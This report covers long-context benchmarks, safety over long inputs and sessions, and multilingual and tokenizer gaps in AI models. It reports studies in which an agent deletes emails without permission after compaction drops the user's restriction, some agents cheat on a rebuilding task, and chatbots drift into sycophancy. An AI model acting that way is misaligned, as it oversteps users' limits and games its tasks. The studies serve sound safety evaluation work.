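The scores have not always gone up. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Anthropic's result fell from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256,000 tokens and from 78.3% to 32.2% at a million. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 80.8% to 87.6% over the same upgrade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, suggested that Opus 4.6 scored so high because it had a very large allowance for reasoning, which Opus 4.7 didn't support. If so, part of the drop reflects how much reasoning each model could do rather than how well it uses its context window. Either way, a customer who moved long retrieval jobs to Opus 4.7 would have had worse results.

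Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes one company as finding "the most consistent long-context performance" of any model it had tried. The company was testing research agents, not retrieval of one of eight similar passages, so its finding can be consistent with the model's retrieval results. On the GraphWalks search task, with inputs between 256,000 and a million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%. Opus 4.7 was slightly behind GPT-5.4 on eight-needle retrieval at about the same lengths, so a model's rank on one long-input test is evidently a weak guide to its rank on another.

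Scores on GraphWalks may now be nearing the maximum as well. NDTV Profit reported that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, but didn't specify whether that was for the search task, the parents task or an average. Scores on the two tasks can differ widely. GPT-5.4 got 32.4% on the parents task, one and a half times its score on the search task. Reasoning settings probably affect scores too, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes four.

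### What near-perfect retrieval leaves open

A score of 96.3% on the eight-needle test is strong evidence that Astra can reach any part of a very long input and tell similar passages apart. If Astra misreads a long contract, failure to find the clause is no longer the likely cause. But the test always specifies what to look for, and the whole answer is in one place. A user who asks whether a contract allows early termination may not know about a clause on page 12 or an annex on page 300 that conflicts with it, so the model has to notice the conflict itself. The right answer may also depend on something the contract leaves out. Chroma cites a separate test, AbsenceBench, on which models got worse at spotting missing text as inputs grew.

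Small error rates also add up when an answer depends on many passages, so a model can do very well on retrieval and still leave something out of a summary. Suppose a summary needs 20 facts and the model finds each one 96.3% of the time, independently. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.963²⁰, or about 47%. At Sol's 73.8%, it is about 0.2%. The true figures should be better, because real facts are usually easier to find than one poem among eight and a model can go back and check.

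A model that scores poorly on retrieval may still reason fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% on the eight-needle MRCR test at a million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests analysis across a whole collection of documents, the same model scored 50.73 out of 100 at that length. This was well below its 80.19 at 128,000 tokens but far above the 11.63 of MiniMax-M1-80k, a Chinese model. Many of the *CorpusQA* questions evidently didn't require the exact ordering that MRCR measures.

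More recent tests keep the length fixed and vary the difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens, along with some longer ones adapted from an existing test. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the basic versions, but scores fell sharply for all of them when the tasks were made harder. This happened well below the maximum length, since 128,000 tokens is about an eighth of these three models' context windows. Most runs had a cap of 16,000 output tokens, however, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

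Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to measure what makes a long-input question hard. They collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and identified the passages that support each answer. Then they calculated three quantities:

- scope = tokens of evidence ÷ all tokens
- dispersion = other text between the first and last pieces of evidence ÷ all other text
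- depth = the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning from evidence to answer

In a document of 100,000 tokens with two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, scope is 1%. If the first passage begins at token 10,001 and the second ends at token 60,000, then 49,000 of the document's 99,000 other tokens lie between them, so dispersion is about 0.49. A question about which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because the model must look up both dates and then compare them. A single-needle test has tiny scope, zero dispersion and usually a depth of one, so it is at the easy end of all three measures.

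The researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. They compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each quantity within the same source, holding the others constant. Higher scope lowered the expected score by 2.1 percentage points, greater depth by 1.6 and higher dispersion by 1.1. Longer input lowered it by 1.7, so length mattered about as much as the number of reasoning steps.

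These effects are modest, and the paper's summary overstates one of them. It says performance falls sharply with length when the evidence is far apart and stays fairly stable when it is close together, but in the main analysis the drops were 2.0 and 1.1 points, respectively. The differences were larger when several difficulties coincided. Questions above the median on all three quantities, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average, though there were only 164 of them. Results also varied by model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with higher scope.

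A test of this kind is more promising than another needle test for comparing the newest models, because researchers can make the questions harder without making the text longer. But Qin and colleagues tested cheaper or smaller models than Astra, and *CorpusQA* and PredicateLongBench covered older ones. For now, the best published long-input results for Astra and Neon come from tests on which both score close to the maximum.

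## Whether safeguards hold in long inputs and long conversations

GPT-6 Astra can find almost any passage in a very long input, but it may not refuse a harmful request in an input that long or obey an instruction from hours earlier. Safety tests of long inputs and sessions cover three different situations: one long document, a long conversation with a person, and a long working session with tools. A long document can put thousands of words between the developer's instructions and the current request. In a long conversation, a model may go along with the user a little more at each turn, until it endorses something it would have rejected at the start. During a working session, compaction may delete a restriction the user set earlier.

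### One long document

Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that very long prompts can weaken a model's refusals. Much shorter documents can be a problem too. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 test cases, each pairing a harmful instruction with related text from the internet that averaged 5,424 words. The instructions asked for summaries, role-play and other common tasks on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and fake news. The researchers gave the instructions to 16 models, most of them from 2024, with and without the text. An automated judge built on GPT-4o mini classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and it was right on 92% of the 500 examples used to check it.

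Every model scored lower with the text, but the scoring exaggerates the drop. Lu and colleagues put the instruction before the text in one run and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without the text, only one answer had to be safe. Suppose a model answers safely with probability p and the text doesn't change that probability. If the two answers were independent, both would be safe with probability p², so a score of 74% would become about 55%. Answers to the same instruction usually resemble each other, so the scoring probably lowers scores by less than this. The last column below shows p².

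| Model | Safe without text | Safe with text | Score if only the scoring changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less than a third of it for Llama 3.1 8B.

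Lu and colleagues then tested whether the length of the text or its subject made the models less safe. They paired 400 instructions with random words, unrelated documents or the original documents, all of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with the original documents. With another 200 instructions, the researchers varied the amount of relevant text. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the amount increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little, so for them the subject mattered more than the length. Perhaps a request about fraud looks more like ordinary office work when it comes with an article about fraud.

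Training can reduce the problem. A separate project, also called *LongSafety* (2024), produced a training set for long inputs. Models trained on it behaved more safely on long inputs without getting worse at other tasks, and some of the improvement carried over to inputs of other lengths.

More recent models do much better when the harmful request is stated explicitly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 such requests, word for word, in text from books. The average safety score across the 15 models they tested was 100% with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of input and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 72% and then to 55%, accounts for more than half of the decline. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 100% at every length.

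These scores are generous because an answer counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum harm rating. A partly helpful answer counted as safe, as did an answer from a model that had overlooked the request.

### Long conversations with a person

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published this in August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It didn't say how often the problem occurred or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

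That October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions and moved sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI compared the August and October versions on new tests it had created, including one for emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the share of acceptable answers rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance and from 77% to 91% for suicide-related conversations. OpenAI also said the new model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

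A single safety score for long conversations can't show whether a model gets less safe as a conversation goes on. To measure that, a tester would have to score the same scenario at different points, such as after 5, 50 and 500 messages.

In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes its tests as typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. These tests show whether a new model can recover from those replies, which is useful because someone in distress may return to an old chat after an upgrade. But a model that recovers might still start making mistakes of its own over a long conversation.

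OpenAI has since worked on risks that build up gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for spotting subtle or changing signs of danger. OpenAI reports that Astra did significantly better than earlier models on conversations with hidden signs of self-harm or violence. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance and self-harm. It again improved on earlier models in a test where automated attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

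Anthropic's results have been less steady. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.5 in 86%. Anthropic thinks part of the gain came from models getting better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them, a skill they need to avoid gradually agreeing with users. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm with Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 was about level with Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although Anthropic found its replies too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm.

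In September, testers found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, so single-message tests alone would have shown only the decline.

Anthropic largely fixed Fable 5's regressions by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its app gives the model. The system prompt also made Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 safer in both short and multi-turn tests. But the system prompt comes at the start of the input, so it gets further from the latest message as the chat grows. This kind of safeguard needs testing in long chats, even if it works in short ones.

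Average scores can also hide a chatbot's gradual shift toward agreeing with the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the reinforcement of delusions. In the chat app, ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, though updated models still showed substantial levels of bad behavior. Conversations with almost the same overall score developed very differently from turn to turn. A chatbot that is mildly sycophantic throughout can have the same average as one that starts well and ends by endorsing a delusion, and the second is probably worse for the user. The study also found large differences between the app and the developer interface.

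### Long working sessions with tools

During a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction that is still in its context window, or compaction may delete the instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion by compaction from the explanation given by Gamage (2026), who found that models got worse at respecting prohibitions as conversations grew and attributed this to attention spread too thin.

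Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested the effect of length without compaction. They gave models harmful and harmless tasks that required several tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to the same tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but to half its starting level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

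Neither change clearly shows a change in safety. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so it was getting worse in general. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but it scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly do the work either. Counting only refusals would make the first model look safer and the second more dangerous. The filler in this comparison was also random tokens, which are unlike the contents of a real session.

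The evidence on compaction is more direct. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once each session passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

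The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This suggests that losing the instruction caused much of the harm, though some summaries may also have made deletion more likely, for example by describing it as the task. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but that is a weaker comparison because it was told to carry on only afterward.

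Across a larger set of tests, compaction kept only 17% of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. The hardest setting joined more than a hundred separate chats, so a summarizer had some reason to treat an early instruction as out of date. But even the best method kept only 28.6% of 126 restrictions from real programming tasks.

Wang and colleagues also varied the input length while keeping the instructions the same. In one set of tool sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of instructions at 10,000 tokens and a smaller share as the input grew. Compacting early may help, but it means compacting more often. If each compaction independently had a 90% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten compactions.

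*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports such losses with stronger models. Agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no work derived from the original. The prompt for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of models, since some compacted more often than others.

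Task scores showed little sign that agents had lost rules during compaction. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores stayed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. An agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, but it can't recover a lost rule that existed only in the conversation. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

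In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. The summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, which include most restrictions on an agent.

Wang and colleagues tested a fairly simple fix in which a separate program collects the user's restrictions and attaches them to every summary. It kept over 90% of the restrictions, but it can't cover problems that nobody has thought to forbid. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests based on this behavior, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

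### Whether better retrieval brings better safety

A model that is better at finding old passages should also be better at finding old rules, and some evidence supports this. Opus 4.6 did far better than GPT-5.4 on eight-needle retrieval and left fewer rules out of its summaries. But this compares only two models, and Salle and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 at medium. Better retrieval also can't recover a rule that compaction has removed.

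Better retrieval can also expose a model to more harmful requests. When Fu and colleagues put harmless requests into 64,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-20b identified only 75% of them. Some of its 99% safety score on harmful requests may therefore come from requests it failed to identify, which a model with better retrieval would have had to refuse. Fu and colleagues also found that models were much less safe when they had to infer a harmful purpose, and that difficulty with retrieval didn't explain the gap.

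Astra is better than Sol at both retrieval and safety, but OpenAI credits new safety training for much of Astra's resistance to misuse. To isolate the effect of length, testers would need to give a current model the same request at many context lengths. The outside studies come closest to this, but they used older or smaller models.

| Study | Same request or rule at several lengths? | Input length | Some of the newest models |
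|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, in a follow-up test | 5,424 words on average | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Yes | Up to 200,000 tokens, or 800,000 for GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Up to 64,000 tokens | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, up to 100,000 tokens | Up to 220,000 tokens | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Salle and colleagues | No | Compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |

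None of these studies includes Astra, Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The system cards cover the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their multi-turn results mostly compare models with each other. They don't show whether Astra is as likely to refuse a request after 900,000 tokens as after 9,000.

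## What it means for a model to support a language

Gemma 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, supports more than 140 languages according to one line of its documentation and more than 35 according to another. Both figures can be right. Google DeepMind trained the models on text in over 140 languages, but it promises "out-of-the-box support" for only 35 or so. When a developer claims to support a language, it can mean at least five things:

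- It has translated the app's menus into that language.
- It names the language on a list of those the model handles.
- Its training data include text in the language.
- Someone has tested the model in the language.
- The model does nearly as well in the language as in English.

Having one kind of support doesn't guarantee the others. For example, OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra in Swahili, which suggests that the company wants Swahili-speaking customers but doesn't show how well Astra answers a medical question in Swahili.

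The hardest case is a language that no developer lists but in which a model replies fluently. Suppose this is true of Walloon, a relative of French spoken in southern Belgium. This suggests that the training data included some Walloon, or at least enough French for the model to imitate Walloon well. But a fluent reply can still be factually wrong, and it may mix the two languages in ways that only a Walloon speaker would notice. People can use the model in Walloon, but nobody knows how well it works. That should worry safety testers, who are likely to choose languages from developers' lists and existing tests and could therefore miss Walloon.

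Anthropic's *Multilingual support* states that Claude can read and write most languages that use standard Unicode characters. Unicode covers nearly every script in modern use, so this condition excludes very few languages. Anthropic gives scores for 15 languages, including English, and advises programmers to test any others they need. Its claim about the other languages has become more modest. When Claude 3.5 was current, Anthropic's *Multilingual Support* described Claude as "highly performant" in languages outside its table of scores. The current version describes Claude as "capable in many languages" beyond those tested.

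### What developers count

The published numbers have mostly grown since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they count different things.

| Date | Model or app | Languages | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 | Languages in which OpenAI tested it |
| July 2023 | Bard, now Gemini | Over 40 | Languages Google listed for the app |
| May 2024 | ChatGPT | Over 50 | Languages of the sign-up pages and settings |
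| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 | Languages Meta listed |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | Languages with published scores |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 12 | Languages Meta listed |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 200 | Languages in the training data |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 119 | Languages and dialects Alibaba listed |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 | Over 35 | Languages with out-of-the-box support |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 | Over 140 | Languages in the training data |
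| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42 | Languages in its broadest published test |

Meta's list of supported languages grew from eight for Llama 3.1 to 12 for Llama 4, released nine months later. Comparing those eight with the 200 languages in Llama 4's training data would suggest 25-fold growth. Counts of training languages are also the easiest to inflate, since a language can count even if it makes up a tiny share of the text.

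A model can improve a lot without adding languages. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has the same two language counts as Gemma 4, over 35 and over 140. On MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 14 languages other than English, Google DeepMind reports an average of 70.7% for the largest Gemma 3 model and 88.4% for the largest Gemma 4 model. Some of that gain probably comes from reasoning, which Gemma 3 did not use.

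The companies behind the three big apps disclose less about their training data. The training section of OpenAI's Astra system card mentions "diverse datasets" but no languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes training on web pages, code, images, audio and video, but doesn't name any languages either. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 states that "output quality varies by language", but its training section doesn't specify which languages are weaker. Outsiders have to rely on test scores to find out which languages a model handles less well.

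### Scores from Spanish to Yoruba

The best-known test of this kind is MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, which others have translated. Anthropic reports Claude's scores on the translated versions as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table below covers three generations of two Claude models, plus Fable 5.2. Only raw scores were available for the 3.5 generation, so its percentages are each score divided by the English one.

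| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Gap between Spanish and Yoruba (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94.6% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% | 48.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.4% | 92.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% | 43.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 64.9% | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 18.5 |
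| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 1.3 |

Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria, but little digital text. In about two years, the gap between Sonnet's scores in Yoruba and Spanish shrank from 32 points to about five. For Haiku, the cheapest Claude model, the gap hardly changed between the first two generations and then fell by three quarters.

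The test conditions also changed, so the table can't show exactly how much the models improved. The 4.5 scores come from an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*. Like the 3.5 scores, they are based on questions that professionals translated into 14 languages. The 5.5 and Fable scores use Global-MMLU, a different translation that covers 42 languages. Anthropic also let the newer models reason as much as possible. Even so, Haiku's Yoruba score rose from 52.7% to 87.0%, which is too large a change to attribute only to the different test.

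Older results from OpenAI show the same pattern. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes tests in Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba that OpenAI's research partners developed with fluent speakers. One was a Yoruba version of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. OpenAI reported scores of 27.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early ChatGPT, and 31.7% for GPT-4. Random guessing would score about 25%, since most of the questions have four options. GPT-4o scored 65.8%, compared with 94.8% in English.

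Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score understates the remaining gap for users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 90.1% right in English and 58.5% in Yoruba, so it made about four times as many mistakes in Yoruba. Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score is 87% of its English score. If it gets 90% right in English, it gets 78.3% right in Yoruba and makes more than twice as many mistakes.

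Model size also matters. Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, while Fable 5.2 scores 1.5% lower. The smallest Gemma 4 model, designed to run on phones, averages 67.4% on MMMLU, 21 points below the largest. Free plans often come with smaller models, so a Yoruba speaker who can't afford a subscription may get much worse answers than the best model's scores suggest.

An average over many languages can hide this problem. A model that scored 90.6% in 13 languages and 60% in the 14th would average 88.4%, the same average as the largest Gemma 4 model. Similarly, Fable 5.1's average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU doesn't show how well it does in Igbo or Chichewa, two of the low-resource languages in the test.

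Global-MMLU may also be close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer tells the best models apart. Anthropic reports an average of 93.6% for Fable 5, only 0.4 points below its successor, Fable 5.1. Three months earlier, Anthropic reported 93.2% for Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5. The apparent improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore no larger than the difference between two models with the same capabilities, and each score comes from a single run.

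### What translated tests leave out

A translated test has the same subject matter as the original. MMLU includes questions on American law and history. A high score on a Yoruba translation of those questions shows that the model can read Yoruba and knows American law, which may be of little use to someone in Lagos with a question about a tenancy agreement. Translation can also introduce mistakes, especially when a machine does the work, as it did for the 26 languages in OpenAI's test of GPT-4.

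Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that the model never has to write in the language. It could understand a Yoruba question, reason about it in English and reply with the letter C. That takes real skill, but a user wants the model to write a clear paragraph in Yoruba with correct tone marks. The model's training data may also include the original English questions, because MMLU has been online since 2020. If the model recognizes a translated question, its score will overstate how well it can answer new ones.

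INCLUDE avoids the first problem by taking its questions, in 44 languages, from academic and professional exams in the regions where people speak each language. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The two tests differ in their languages and questions, so the 2.7-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of translation, but it fits the expectation that local knowledge is harder for a model than translated knowledge. In the Fable 5.1 system card three months later, Anthropic covered only Global-MMLU and MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, and left out INCLUDE, on which Mythos 5 had the most room to improve.

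Outside groups designed all three tests, but Anthropic ran them. The scores measure only knowledge, so they don't show whether a model that understands Yoruba almost as well as English also refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Yoruba.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Even a model that is equally good in two languages may need far more tokens for one of them. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build it by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Common English words soon become single tokens. If the sample contains little Khmer, Khmer words stay in small pieces, and a single Khmer character, which takes three bytes to store, may need up to three tokens.

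To measure the effect, a researcher can take the same text in two languages and count the tokens:

token ratio = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English original

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) did this with professional translations of 1,997 sentences from English news articles. The table shows some of the results. The OpenAI tokenizer in the table is o200k, which GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models use.

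| Language | OpenAI o200k | Google Gemma 3 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median ratio of the translation's token count to the English text's was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The tokenizer accounts for only part of this, because a translation can also have more characters. The French text has 18% more characters than the English, and o200k uses 15% more tokens per character for it, which gives a ratio of 1.36 (1.18 × 1.15).

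The choice of tokenizer matters much more for some languages than for others. Khmer's token count relative to English is nearly six times as high with Tekken as with Gemma 3's tokenizer, while Tahitian's is similar across all four tokenizers. A language's alphabet doesn't reliably predict this ratio. Tahitian uses Latin letters, but its ratio is higher than Hindi's on three of the four tokenizers.

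Serval also tested how much the sample matters by training small tokenizers on English and French text from the European Parliament. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it from a quarter to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest amount of text in a language therefore achieves most of the reduction in its token count, at least when the tokenizer handles only two languages. A commercial tokenizer has to divide its vocabulary among dozens of languages and computer code.

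Ratios to English can't be used to compare developers, because the English token count also varies between tokenizers. The newest Claude tokenizer Serval measured, which Fable 5.1 uses, has a ratio of 1.45 for French, better than Qwen3's. But it used about 84,000 tokens for the English news text, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. For the French version, it used 122,000 tokens and Tekken used 71,000.

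Studies of African languages give a wider range of figures, partly because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) compared 120 short programming lessons and error messages. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, they found an average ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba, higher than for Bengali (1.56) or Tamil (2.09), even though Yoruba uses Latin letters. They suspect that the marks above and below its letters break words into pieces. The Yoruba figure is provisional because the text was machine-translated.

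*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a ratio of only 1.85 for Yoruba on the same tokenizer, but this ratio compares tokens per word in Yoruba and English. It equals the ratio of total tokens only if the translation has as many words as the original. The same limitation applies to the paper's ratio of 7.36 for Amharic, the most widely spoken language of Ethiopia. If an Amharic translation has 30% fewer words than the English text, the ratio of total tokens is 7.36 × 0.7, or about 5.2.

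Somide's figures are more useful for comparing tokenizers on one language, since the number of words is then the same. The Yoruba figure fell from 2.55 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.85 on o200k, and the Amharic figure fell from 9.68 to 7.36. On Gemma 4's tokenizer, the Amharic figure is 2.47. N'Ko, a script for West African languages, has not seen similar gains, and its figure stays close to nine on all of these tokenizers.

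### What a million tokens hold

In a language with a token ratio of three, slightly lower than Khmer's on o200k, a million-token window holds as much text as about 333,000 tokens of English. By the three-quarters rule, that is equivalent to about 250,000 English words instead of 750,000.

Developers charge by the token, so a document costs three times as much to send in a language that needs three times as many tokens as English. It can cost more than that where a developer charges extra for long inputs. For example, sending Astra an English document of 100,000 tokens costs $1.00. The same document in the other language takes 300,000 tokens and costs $6.00, because Astra's price per token doubles for the whole input once it passes 272,000 tokens.

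Long conversations can run into the same problem with a much lower ratio. Serval simulated a chat that grows by 5,000 English tokens a turn, or the French equivalent at a ratio of 1.41, and resends its whole history each turn without caching. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. The French chat passes that threshold on turn 29 and the English one on turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, a turn in French costs 2.8 times as much as one in English.

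Computation can grow faster than the token count. Under full attention, tripling the tokens requires about nine times as many comparisons. *The Token Tax* (2025) includes a thought exercise in which doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training. For most purposes this overstates the increase, because attention accounts for only part of a model's computation. According to Serval, the study also found lower accuracy in African languages that need more tokens per word. But those languages usually have less training text as well, so better tokenizers alone might not close the gap.

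A high ratio causes more trouble in consumer apps because their windows are smaller. If ChatGPT still uses o200k, the free plan's 12 or so pages of input shrink to less than four in Khmer. A Khmer speaker's chat also fills the window after about a third as much conversation as an English speaker's, so the app has to drop or summarize earlier messages sooner and may lose any warning sign or restriction in them. A safety test that counts length in tokens would miss this difference, because 20,000 tokens of Khmer is a much shorter conversation than 20,000 tokens of English.

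## How safety behaviour differs between languages

Researchers usually compare how reliably a model declines harmful requests in two languages by calculating the refusal gap:

refusal gap = share of harmful requests declined in English − share declined in the other language

A gap in refusal rates between languages can overstate the gap in harmful answers, because some replies that aren't refusals are off topic or make no sense. Suppose testers give a model the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and it declines 95 in English and 60 in Somali, a gap of 35 percentage points. If 30 of the other 40 Somali replies are off topic or make no sense, and the remaining ten give harmful help, compared with five in English, the gap in harmful answers is five points.

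### When a model doesn't understand the request

Real results can differ from the refusal gap even more than this. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four models from 2024 with downloadable weights on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models have seven to nine billion weights, so they can run on a home computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and unclear output. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labeled by hand the 34 of 800 replies that Claude declined to classify, and also checked 74 of Claude's labels and agreed with all of them.

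| Model | Refused in English | Harmful answers in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful answers in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 93 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Qwen had a gap of 71 points but gave four harmful answers in both English and Somali. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English. Gemma had the smallest gap but probably gave the most usable harmful answers in Somali, because nine of its ten were coherent, while none of the other models' 20 were. Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma replied helpfully to 32% of them and the other models to at most 2%, so these models were bad at Somali in general.

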